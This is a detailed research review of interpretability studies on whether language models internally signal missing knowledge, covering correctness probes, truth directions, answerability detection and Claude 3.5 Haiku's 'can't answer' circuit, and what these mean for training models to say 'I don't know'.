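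On arithmetic, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence predicted correctness better than the direction did, partly because of the choice of layer. Layer 76 of 80 was chosen using TriviaQA. At layer 32 the direction's AUROC on arithmetic was 0.979, but finding that layer would have required some arithmetic questions to test on. On GSM8K the direction was no better than guessing, and even at the best layer its AUROC was only 0.625.

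AUROC also measures only whether the scores are in the right order, while a model that abstains needs a cut-off as well. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues turned the direction into a classifier with a cut-off chosen on TriviaQA. For Llama 3.3 70B, the classifier was 52% accurate on arithmetic, although the AUROC was 0.835. A direction and cut-off fitted to arithmetic questions reached 94%. A fine-tuned model could have the same problem. If it learned from trivia how much certainty is enough to answer, it might correctly find one chemistry question less certain than another and still answer both.

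About 160 questions were enough to give the probe a robust direction, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of 48,540. If a simple average over 160 examples can find the direction, gradient descent on thousands of abstention examples should find it easily. This makes it plausible that abstention fine-tuning reuses the direction, but doesn't show that it does.

Most of the six models are instruction-tuned, so the signal could come from instruction tuning rather than pre-training. Only Llama 3.1 8B appears not to be instruction-tuned. Its AUROC was the second highest of the six on TriviaQA (0.804) and the highest on arithmetic (0.858), but the lowest on Cities (0.732, against at least 0.840 for the others). The signal therefore probably doesn't require instruction tuning, although tuning may help the direction generalize to some new kinds of question.

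### Abstentions and the errors that slip through

Some of these models wrote "I don't know" even though the prompt instructed them to answer in a fixed format. The questions they declined to answer scored low on the correctness direction, mostly below the ones they answered incorrectly. Mistral 7B abstained when asked for the birth year of Victoria, a member of the German royal family, and that question had one of the lowest scores in the set. The questions about Darwin and Einstein, whose birth years the model gave correctly, had some of the highest. Some questions it answered incorrectly also scored high, including one about A. A. Milne, whose birth year it gave as 1892 instead of 1882.

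Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest on this basis that the direction may measure confidence, and that a model abstains only when its confidence is very low. Their method partly produces this pattern, because they counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they computed the direction, so abstentions helped define its low end. But they also counted ordinary errors as wrong, so this choice alone would not place abstentions below errors. Recomputing the direction without the abstentions could show whether the pattern remains.

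If the model abstains only at the extreme, many errors must lie just above it, where the model has some sign of trouble but answers anyway. Ferrando and colleagues looked for that sign in Gemma 2B IT, a small instruction-tuned model from the generation before Gemma 2. They removed the questions on which the model abstained, leaving only right and wrong answers. Using an SAE trained on layer 13 of 18, they read the latents at the last token of the chat template, just before the answer. For each latent, they took the difference between its average activation before right answers and before wrong ones, then divided it by the standard error of that difference. They picked one latent by the same max-min rule as before.

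The top-ranked "unknown" latent predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary web text, it is active where information is missing or withheld, for example in reports that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation" or that a patient's condition "was not disclosed". The latent therefore seems to represent something like "this is not known" in general, which would make it a natural input for a model that has to say "I don't know".

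Unlike the entity-recognition latents, this latent comes from an SAE trained on a chat-tuned model and is read at the end of the prompt instead of at the name. Chat fine-tuning could have produced it, but the experiment has no base model for comparison. It may also overlap with entity recognition more than its position suggests. Questions about obscure films produce more errors than questions about famous ones, so a latent at the end of the prompt that only encoded whether the film is familiar would also predict errors. A sharper test would compare the attributes that the model gets right with those it gets wrong for a single well-known film.

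### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

A text embedding is a fairly weak baseline for a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model. A second language model of similar size is a stronger one. If a probe on Gemma's activations predicts Llama's errors as well as a probe on Llama's own activations, then Llama's activations provide no special information about Llama's knowledge.

Kadavath and colleagues made an early version of this comparison with two 12-billion-parameter models that shared an architecture but had different pre-training data. They looked at the trivia questions that only one of the two models answered correctly. Each model's average P(IK) was slightly higher on the questions it got right. Model A averaged 0.463 on the 650 questions that only it answered correctly and 0.408 on the 826 that only model B did. Model B averaged 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on model A's.

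They also trained each model to predict the other's success. Predictors of model B's success reached an AUROC of 0.872 when training started from B and 0.846 when it started from A. Predictors of model A's success reached 0.863 from either starting point.

Results were more negative for larger models. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and found that Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. Qwen might simply have known more of the answers and checked Llama's against them, so the researchers repeated the test without showing the answers. They again found little sign that a model has private knowledge of its own correctness.

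Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that such comparisons can hide self-knowledge because models of similar size succeed and fail on largely the same questions. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B had the same outcome on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. If Gemma's activations contain a signal of whether Gemma will succeed, that signal also correctly predicts Llama's success or failure on about four factual questions in five, although it is only about Gemma.

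They trained probes on all questions as usual but tested them only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On the full test sets, a model's own activations had shown no consistent advantage over other models' activations. On the disagreements, its own activations did better in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets, by about 5%. The advantage grew from the early and middle layers onwards, which fits the idea that it comes from looking up stored facts. On maths questions, there was no advantage at any layer.

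For factual questions, the activations seem to contain some self-knowledge and a much larger component that any similar model shares. The labels in abstention fine-tuning depend on what the particular model knows, but if two models agree on 80% of questions, most of their labels would be the same. A model could then fit most of its training examples by using general difficulty, and signals specific to itself would help only on the remaining questions. Difficulty may still be a signal that the base model already had, so this would not rule out reuse. But relying on difficulty would make abstention less reliable on facts that one model missed and others learned.

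### Code, mathematics and reasoning

Code suits this research because tests can show whether it works. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave 444 programming tasks from the benchmark LiveCodeBench to the tuned model Qwen3-4B, which solved 40% of them at the first attempt. A linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt predicted which tasks the model would solve at that attempt, with an AUROC of 0.881.

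Longer prompts tend to describe harder tasks, and prompt length alone scored 0.657. Di Cicco therefore estimated how each of the 2,560 numbers in the activation varies with prompt length, subtracted that variation, and retrained the probe. The probe still scored 0.842, so length explains only a small part of the result.

However, a prompt's words carry much more information than its length. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, compared probes with a classifier based on TF-IDF, which represents a text by how often it uses each word and gives rare words more weight. On LiveCodeBench, the probe for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B scored 0.91 and the word-based classifier 0.86. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the word-based classifier scored higher, at 0.83 against the probe's 0.81. Di Cicco did not run this control, so it is unclear how much of the 0.842 could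 be achieved from the prompt's words alone.

Lugoloobi and colleagues compared difficulty for people with difficulty for the model, using about 4,000 competition maths problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. Probes recovered the human ratings with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, and the model's own success rate with correlations of 0.40 to 0.64. Yet the estimate of the model's success predicted its failures better than the human ratings did, which shows that the probes captured more than how hard people find a problem. This does not show self-knowledge in the stricter sense, since problems that are hard for one language model may be hard for others, as the maths results of Ashuach and colleagues suggest.

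The signal also became weaker as the model reasoned for longer. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, has three reasoning settings. From the lowest to the highest, its accuracy on maths rose from 87% to 92%, while the AUROC of a linear probe on the prompt fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A non-linear probe still reached 0.76 at the highest setting, so some of the information was there in a form the linear probe missed. Such a decline is to be expected, because a long chain of reasoning can lead the model to solve a problem that looked hopeless at first, or to get an easy one wrong.

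Reading the activations a little way into the reasoning may then work better. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. On synthetic logic questions, a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted the eventual result with an AUROC of 0.758, counting only answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. The probabilities the model assigned to those tokens gave an AUROC of 0.515.

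Much of this gap disappeared under better controls. On a second set of 1,164 questions, Kirin added simple facts about each question to the baseline, such as the length of the proof it required. The baseline then scored 0.681, the probe 0.683 and the two together 0.734, though the confidence interval for the improvement from combining them just included zero. Difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, because when Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs.

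Even in this comparison, the activations contained little information that was not also in the text. A word-based classifier that read the same 48 tokens picked the right answer in 75% of the pairs. The probe worked mainly when the wrong answer reached its conclusion sooner (76% of such pairs, against 52% of the others), so both methods may have detected reasoning that concluded too quickly. The same-question test was inconclusive on GSM8K. Kirin found that the prompt alone predicted little beyond difficulty.

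For factual questions, the model looks up the relevant fact while reading the prompt, so the result of the lookup can already be in its activations when it starts to answer. For multi-step problems, the model still has to do much of the work that determines the result. It should therefore be easier to base abstention before answering on an internal signal for factual questions than for reasoning problems.

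### One signal or several

The failure on GSM8K could mean that trivia and maths have separate correctness signals. Probes trained on maths do predict success on maths (up to 0.84 for greedy answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, averaged over three datasets), so the information is often available, but not along the direction learned from trivia.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found a similar split among factual questions. When they computed a direction from each dataset in turn, the directions from the narrow datasets were mostly close to orthogonal, that is, at right angles. Cities and Notable People were an exception. For this kind of probe, the angle has a direct meaning. Let w₁ and w₂ be the directions from two datasets, with an angle θ between them. If one scores the second dataset along w₁, the average gap between right and wrong answers is

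w₁·w₂ / ‖w₁‖ = ‖w₂‖ cos θ

When the two directions are at a right angle, the gap is zero, so the first direction does not separate right from wrong answers on average in the second dataset.

Datasets can share a signal and still give nearly orthogonal directions. Suppose that each dataset's direction is the sum of a shared signal s and a dataset-specific cue, such as the typical length of obscure city names. If the cues are orthogonal to s and to each other, and three times as long as s, the cosine between any two directions is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. Averaging the directions from nine such datasets shrinks the combined cue to the length of s, so the average has a cosine of 0.71 with s, compared with 0.32 for a single dataset's direction. Similar averaging would explain why TriviaQA, which covers a wide range of topics, gave the direction that transferred best.

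*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports the same pattern for a different task, judging text that already contains an answer. A probe trained on TruthfulQA, a set of common misconceptions, scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, a collection of hallucinated answers. A probe trained on HaluEval itself scored 0.99, and the cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was 0.08. Training on more than one dataset improved transfer in all five tuned models tested. For Qwen2-7B, the improvement on science questions was 31 percentage points.

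Joint training might succeed because one classifier can combine several unrelated signals, so a task absent from the training data is a better test for a shared signal. Kadavath and colleagues held out GSM8K and found that training on four kinds of question instead of trivia alone raised the AUROC on it from 0.624 to 0.752. This favours a shared component, but two of the added tasks, arithmetic and Python, are closer to GSM8K than trivia is, and the training changed the whole model.

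Most likely, probes detect a signal of correctness that many factual questions share, mixed with cues specific to each dataset. The signal for multi-step problems is probably separate or much weaker. Abstention fine-tuning on a narrow set of questions could then teach the model to say "I don't know" mainly in response to the dataset-specific cues, even if the base model has the shared signal.

The part of the signal that is shared across domains may reflect the model's own judgement of its answer rather than the answer's correctness. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) separated whether an answer is objectively right from whether the model later judges it to be right, which usually coincide. The component linked to the model's judgement kept its meaning in all eight transfers between domains, while the component linked to objective correctness did not,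 and often pointed the wrong way in the new domain. A model that learned to abstain by using the transferable component would express its doubts on unfamiliar topics but would still give wrong answers that it doesn't doubt.

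## What the signals measure: recall of stored associations, truth, or answerability

Cheang and colleagues argue that a model's hidden states mainly show whether it is drawing on stored associations, and contain much less information about whether its answer is true. The two usually go together because a model that has stored a lot about a person tends to answer questions about that person correctly. But a model can recall something strongly and still be wrong. If abstention fine-tuning reuses a signal of recall, the tuned model will keep making confident mistakes of this kind.

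### Right and wrong answers from the same association

Barack Obama and Chicago often appear together in pre-training text. A model that has stored this association may complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which Cheang and colleagues count as correct. Obama taught law in Chicago but studied in other cities, so even this completion shows how an association can be mistaken for a fact. The model may also complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which is wrong. A model that gives Portland as Brenda Johnston's birthplace is wrong for a different reason. It has stored almost nothing about Johnston, and her name has little influence on the answer.

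The researchers therefore divide answers into three groups. Factual associations are correct answers. Associated hallucinations are wrong answers that rely on what the model has stored about the subject, such as the claim that Obama was born in Chicago. Unassociated hallucinations are wrong answers that do not rely on stored information about the subject, such as the claim that Johnston was born in Portland.

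To build a dataset, they took people from Wikidata and had the base models LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 complete sentences about four relations: father, mother, spouse and date of birth. They then sorted the wrong answers with an intervention. They blocked attention to the subject's tokens, much as Geva and colleagues had done, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. The measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions before (P) and after (Q) the intervention:

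JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. With base-2 logarithms, JS runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For example, if Chicago and one other city are the only candidates, and blocking the subject lowers Chicago's probability from 80% to 10%, JS is about 0.40. A wrong answer counted as associated if its JS was above the average for the model's correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

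| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual associations | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated hallucinations make up about 16% of LLaMA's errors and 14% of Mistral's, but their share depends heavily on how well known the subject of the question is. The researchers split the subjects into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. For the least popular group, 5% of LLaMA's answers were correct, 1% were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated hallucinations. For the most popular group, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated hallucinations therefore rise from about 1% of LLaMA's errors in the least popular group to nearly 30% in the most popular. If users mostly ask about well-known people, associated hallucinations will be more common in practice than in the dataset as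 a whole.

### What a probe can separate

When the model recalls little about the subject, the vector at the prompt's last token mostly reflects the prompt's wording, which is the same for many subjects. At layer 25 of LLaMA, the average cosine similarity between last-token vectors was about 0.5 among unassociated hallucinations, where recall fails, but only about 0.2 among associated hallucinations and among correct answers. The vectors for unassociated hallucinations therefore lie fairly close together, while those for associated hallucinations are scattered among the vectors for correct answers.

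Cheang and colleagues then trained separate detectors for each kind of error, using 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers each time. These are the AUROCs:

| Signal | LLaMA, unassociated | LLaMA, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

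A single overall AUROC can hide this difference. For a fixed probe, the AUROC on a mixture of errors is a weighted average:

AUROC = p · AUROC(associated) + (1 − p) · AUROC(unassociated)

Here p is the share of errors that are associated. A probe that matched both of LLaMA's last-token results would score 0.89 at that model's natural proportion, p = 0.16, even though it would be poor at detecting the associated errors, which are about one in six.

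The proportions also matter for abstention fine-tuning. R-Tuning labels every wrong answer as uncertain, whatever the cause of the error. On the LLaMA data, a model that abstained on all the unassociated hallucinations and nothing else would match 89% of these labels, but 29% of the answers it gave would still be wrong. A signal of recall is therefore enough to fit most of the training data. When the researchers tried such fine-tuning, the model learned to abstain on unassociated hallucinations far more readily than on associated ones.

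### How much the labelling decides

Some of these results follow from how the researchers defined the groups. They selected associated hallucinations for their dependence on attention to the subject, so a strong flow of attention in that group is expected, as they acknowledge. They point out that corrupting the subject's vectors also changes associated hallucinations more than unassociated ones. I don't think this is very independent evidence, because those vectors can affect the last token only through attention, which the labels already measure. The lengths of the vectors are better evidence. In LLaMA's middle layers, the subject vectors are about as long for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, but about 5% shorter for unassociated hallucinations.

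The labels also partly sort errors by confidence. Blocking the subject changes little when a model spreads its probability over many possible fathers, but it can lower the probability of a confident answer based on the subject much more. The labeling therefore probably selects confident errors as associated hallucinations, which would explain why the answer's probability is useless for detecting them.

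The probe's AUROC of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72) is clearly above chance, so the activations contain something that separates associated hallucinations from correct answers, though it may not be truth. Every associated hallucination has a JS above the average for correct answers, while many correct answers fall below that average, so a probe could exceed 0.5 just by recognising correct answers that rely weakly on the subject. It could also use the relation, if the model makes more associated errors about fathers than about birth dates. Matching right and wrong answers on relation and JS would show how well the probe performs without these cues.

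However, 0.69 may underestimate what the model encodes, because the last-token probe used only the final layer, where activations are largely specialised for predicting the next token. A middle layer might have done better. The experiments also cover only short completions about people, in two fairly small models. They are good evidence that recall is the largest part of the signal before an answer, but weaker evidence that there is no separate signal of truth.

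### Directions for the truth of a statement

Other researchers have found directions that seem to track truth more closely. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave LLaMA-2 models complete statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They recorded the residual stream at the final full stop and subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones.

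The resulting directions transferred between very different topics. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", classified translations of Spanish words with over 95% accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested whether wording could explain this transfer. A classifier given only the text scored 0.49, while the published probes scored 0.97 in both models.

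The directions do not simply measure how probable a text is. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, although "France" makes the statement false. Among negated statements about Spanish words, truth and probability had a correlation of −0.89. Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones on datasets with such negative correlations.

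In steering experiments on the 13-billion-parameter model, adding a direction learned from statements about cities and their negations moved the model's true-or-false output for false translations 85% of the way to its output for true ones. Subtracting the direction moved the output for true translations 97% of the way to the output for false ones. However, a direction learned only from likely and unlikely text produced shifts of 70% and 54%, so the steering results are less specific to truth than the classification results.

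Even the classification results have limits. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that on a transfer from "larger than" to "smaller than", the probe scored 0.07 for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 for the 70-billion-parameter model. A score near zero means that the probe reliably gave the opposite answer. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a direction may sometimes encode "close association", as between Beijing and China, which gives the right answer for plain statements but the wrong one for negated statements. This is similar to the recall signal of Cheang and colleagues.

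Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found the same reversal inside a single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At every layer, they trained a probe on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested it on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10, the probe's AUROC was nearly perfect on plain statements but close to zero on negated ones. In the middle layers, the probe worked for both. The truth directions for arithmetic, and for statements that required counting cities in a list, emerged later and were less stable across layers.

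Most of these statements are also easy to judge. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, built more plausible falsehoods and only partly confirmed the earlier findings. Transfer to the model's own generated text, the case that matters most for abstention, remained difficult.

### How both findings can hold

Cheang and colleagues record activations before the model answers, when it has recalled something but there is no statement yet to evaluate. Marks and Tegmark record them after a complete statement, which the model can compare with what it has stored.

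Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, worked out how such a comparison could produce a truth direction. They trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of two subjects, each followed by an attribute, where the attributes were either both correct or both random. After the first attribute, the residual stream contains a term of the form

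β₁u(recalled) − β₂u(stated)

Here u(recalled) is the vector for the attribute the model has stored, u(stated) is the vector for the attribute in the text, and β₁ and β₂ are positive numbers. If the two attributes match, the vectors partly cancel and the squared length is (β₁ − β₂)². If the attributes differ, the vectors are at right angles in this model and the squared length is β₁² + β₂², which is larger. The normalisation step turns this difference in length into a difference that a linear probe can detect.

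The signal helps predict text because false statements tend to occur together. In a set of annotated news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods were independent. So pre-training could create a truth direction without training to abstain. In the toy model, the direction appeared only after the model had memorised the facts.

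On this account, "true" means "agrees with what the model has stored". If the model's strongest association for Obama's birthplace is Chicago, then "Obama was born in Chicago" will match that association and look true. If the model has also stored Honolulu and retrieves it when judging the statement, the mismatch could reveal an error that was undetectable before the model answered. A truth direction can therefore work well on ordinary falsehoods, which conflict with the model's stored associations, but miss many associated hallucinations, which come from them. The evidence for this mechanism comes from a very small model, and nobody has shown that large models compute truth in the same way.

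Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, offer more direct evidence that the answer itself adds information. They trained probes on the tokens of generated answers in 12 models, then blocked attention to the key words of the question. This changed the probe's prediction for some answers but not others. The answers for which it changed tended to be about popular entities and were more often correct. For less popular entities, the probe relied more on the answer, and its predictions stayed largely the same even when the researchers removed the question.

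The researchers grouped the answers by whether the verdict changed, which partly guarantees this separation. The test without the question is better evidence because it uses a different intervention. A model cannot abstain in its first word based on whatever these probes detect in the answer. It could use that information only to retract an answer or to check a draft during a hidden chain of reasoning.

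### Whether a text contains the answer

When a question comes with a document, a model can be right to abstain even on a topic it knows well. One passage in SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, states that Norman architecture preceded Early Gothic. The question is what came after Early Gothic. A model may recall the answer from pre-training, but the passage does not contain it. Conversely, a model can answer a question about something unfamiliar if the passage contains the answer. RepLiQA, a dataset of documents written so that models cannot know their contents, includes a passage about a Greenleaf Cafe that organises "Saturday Morning Miles". The cafe is unfamiliar, but a question about its event is easy to answer from the text. Answerability in this sense depends on both the question and the passage, and differs from both recall and truth.

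Linear probes for it date back at least to Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*. They measured detection with F1, which combines the share of flagged questions that really are unanswerable with the share of unanswerable questions that get flagged. These are the results for Flan-UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters, on real search queries from the dataset Natural Questions:

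| Prompt | F1 of the model's own abstentions | F1 of a probe on its last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.8 | 87.3 |
| With a hint that the question may be unanswerable | 83.9 | 87.9 |

The hint hardly changed the information available to a probe, but it greatly changed how the model used that information. Fine-tuning that reused an existing signal would have a similar effect. Removing the linear answerability signal from Flan-UL2 on SQuAD also reduced the F1 of its abstentions from 50.1 to 31.2, so the model appears to use part of that signal. But all three models in the study were instruction-tuned, so the signal may have come from that training.

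Probes trained on one dataset did worse on the other two, but still well above a baseline that read the first layer. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE latents would transfer better, since an SAE learns its dictionary without answerability labels. They searched SAEs with about 131,000 latents for latents that separated answerable from unanswerable SQuAD questions in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2. The best latents were about 80% accurate on SQuAD, compared with 90% for a linear probe on the residual stream.

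Transfer was uneven for both methods. A few latents matched the probe on a dataset with questions similar to SQuAD's, but they did badly on yes/no questions. At layer 31, several latents and the probe worked well on equations with missing variables, but at layer 20 they did much less well. The probe did poorly on questions about the age of a celebrity or a person with a randomly generated name, while some latents did better. The supplied text never gives the age, so this last test depends on recognising the person, and there is little reason to expect a probe for missing text to pass it.

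For every dataset, the SAEs contained at least one latent with over 80% accuracy, but searching on SQuAD did not find it. Combining up to five latents improved results on SQuAD but not on new datasets. In the smaller Gemma 2 2B and in base models, the best latents reached only around 70%, which suggests that instruction tuning and scale both strengthen this signal. Abstention fine-tuning on one kind of unanswerable question could likewise miss the signals that work for other kinds.

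Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, used a simpler method than a trained classifier and generally obtained better transfer to new datasets. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT, they subtracted the average activation for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones, and used the resulting direction to detect unanswerable questions. The classifier was slightly better on the dataset it was trained on, but on new datasets the share of unanswerable questions it caught fell by 30%, compared with 7% for the direction. The classifier still transferred better to MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts.

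Part of the remaining loss came from the cut-off. When the researchers reset it using examples from each new dataset, without changing the direction, performance came within 2.6% of directions learned on the same dataset. With the reset cut-offs, the directions also reached F1 scores of 71 to 79 on SelfAware, which includes subjective and philosophical questions with no settled answer. They scored only 59 to 62 on questions with false premises, so even a fairly general direction does not cover every reason to abstain.

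It is also uncertain whether this direction represents answerability. Lavi and colleagues computed candidate directions at many layers and token positions, then chose the one that most increased the probability of the first token of "unanswerable", the word their prompt told the model to use. At the highest steering strength, this direction made the models abstain on 97% of unanswerable questions and 95% of answerable ones. A direction that pushes the model to abstain, whatever the reason, would have the same effect. But the direction identified unanswerable questions better than the models' own responses did, so it cannot only reflect their final decision. It may combine a signal that the answer is missing with an early tendency to abstain.

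## From a missing-knowledge signal to the words "I don't know"

A model may answer a question even when it has an internal signal that it doesn't know the answer. Explaining abstention therefore requires finding a trigger, an output state, and the connection between them. The trigger is activity that indicates missing knowledge, such as Gemma 2's unknown-entity latent or a low score on a correctness direction. The output state is activity that makes the model more likely to start its response with words like "I don't know". If abstention fine-tuning reuses an existing signal, it has to connect that signal to an output state. Models that already abstain give some idea of what this connection looks like.

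### Triggers without abstention

A linear probe on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B identified unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, which is the average of its accuracy on answerable and on unanswerable questions. The model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones, according to the forum post *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*. The probe may have relied on information that the model never uses, so this gap doesn't prove that the model had a working trigger for abstention.

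Reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before answering, provide more direct evidence. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that these models often show signs of recognising that a question is unanswerable while they reason, and then answer it anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) measured this on questions that leave out necessary information. After further training with reinforcement learning, Qwen3-Thinking detected the omission 77.8% of the time but abstained only 63.6% of the time. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the figures were 64.7% and 52.7%. Each model therefore failed to abstain on at least 18% of the questions where it had detected the omission.

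*Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* measured trigger and output separately, using maths and coding problems that are impossible as stated. In instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a single direction separated possible from impossible problems before the model wrote anything. A second direction, defined by whether the model's response showed awareness that the problem was impossible, was only partially aligned with the first. Steering along the first direction changed how often the models pointed out the impossibility, while steering along random directions did not. The trigger therefore influenced the output, but too weakly to determine it.

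### The default circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the path from trigger to output for a few questions put to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their main tool was a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but is trained to reproduce what the model's MLP layers compute. Its dictionary has 30 million items, called features, and only a few are active at a time.

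For each prompt, the researchers calculated how much every active feature contributed to later features and to the next word, and drew the results as an attribution graph. The graph describes the transcoder's approximation of Claude, so they then changed the same features in Claude itself to test the graph's predictions.

The chat format affects whether Claude 3.5 Haiku guesses or abstains. Without it, the model continues "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asks in a chat which sport Batkin plays and requests a one-word answer, Claude apologises and says it cannot find a record of such a sports figure. The weights are the same in both cases, so something in the chat format must help to switch abstention on.

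Lindsey and colleagues worked backwards from the first word of the apology and found two competing pathways. Features related to sport make Claude more likely to name a sport, while a group of "can't answer" features makes it more likely to apologise. For Batkin, the second effect is stronger. The "can't answer" features are also active when the Assistant, the character that Claude plays in a chat, challenges the premise of a question or says it has too little information.

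Two groups of features activate the "can't answer" features. The first group responds to almost any conversation between a human and the Assistant and activates them directly, whatever the question is about, so Claude abstains by default in a chat. The second group represents unfamiliar names. Its input comes from the tokens of "Michael Batkin" and from a general feature for first names, which suggests that Claude also treats a name as unfamiliar by default.

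When the prompt names Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" features. The pathways for basketball and for naming a sport then determine the answer.

A rough formula captures the logic:

c = max(0, d + u − k)

Here c is the activity of the "can't answer" features, d is the default push from the chat format, u is the push from an unfamiliar name and k is the inhibition from known-entity and known-answer features. With invented values of d = 2 and u = 1, Batkin's name gives c = 3. If Jordan's name gives u = 0 and k = 4, c is zero and Claude answers. In this arrangement, the decisive signal is one of knowledge being present. Claude abstains when that signal is missing, and the unfamiliar-name features only reinforce the result. (Whether such features arose during fine-tuning is a separate matter, which requires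 a comparison with the base model.)

### A familiar name and a missing fact

The circuit can fail when a question concerns a well-known person but asks for something that Claude doesn't know. When asked to name one paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, Claude replied that it could not confidently name a paper.

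The graph for Batson closely resembles the one for Batkin. Features for the Assistant format and two unfamiliar-name features activate the "can't answer" group, and none of the known-answer features from the Jordan prompt are active. For Karpathy, several of those known-answer and known-entity features are active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibit the "can't answer" features. Once Claude starts answering, a famous deep learning paper is a reasonable guess.

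Anthropic describes such errors as cases in which Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person. The Karpathy error doesn't quite fit that description, because Claude had plenty of information about him, though not the particular fact, and its guess seems to depend on what he works on. The error looks more like what Cheang and colleagues call associated hallucinations, in which the model draws on real associations with the subject but produces something false.

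Lindsey and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the features on all four prompts:

| Question | Change | Claude's response |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Activate known-answer and known-entity features | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | Inhibit known-answer features | Sometimes answers with a word like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | Activate unfamiliar-name features | Does not abstain |
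| A paper by Batson | Activate known-answer features | Makes up an answer |
| A paper by Karpathy | Strongly inhibit known-answer and known-entity features | Eventually abstains |

Changing the known-answer features produced made-up answers about Batkin and Batson, and abstention or signs of doubt about Karpathy and Jordan. The Karpathy result is the most useful because it corrects a naturally occurring error. It suggests that the "can't answer" response was already available and that recognising the name suppressed it.

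Activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan prompt did not cause abstention, which surprised the researchers. A large k in the formula could explain this, because adding u = 1 to the Jordan prompt still gives 2 + 1 − 4 = −1, which is below zero. An unfamiliar-name signal might then matter only when recognition is weak. But the experiment could also have failed because the graph left out important parts of the mechanism.

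The researchers suspect that the circuit they found is incomplete, because they had to change the features by large amounts, compared with their normal activity, before the responses changed in interesting ways. Their method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why a token attends to one name more than another. They obtained satisfying graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the four prompts show that this mechanism exists in Claude, but not how often Claude uses it.

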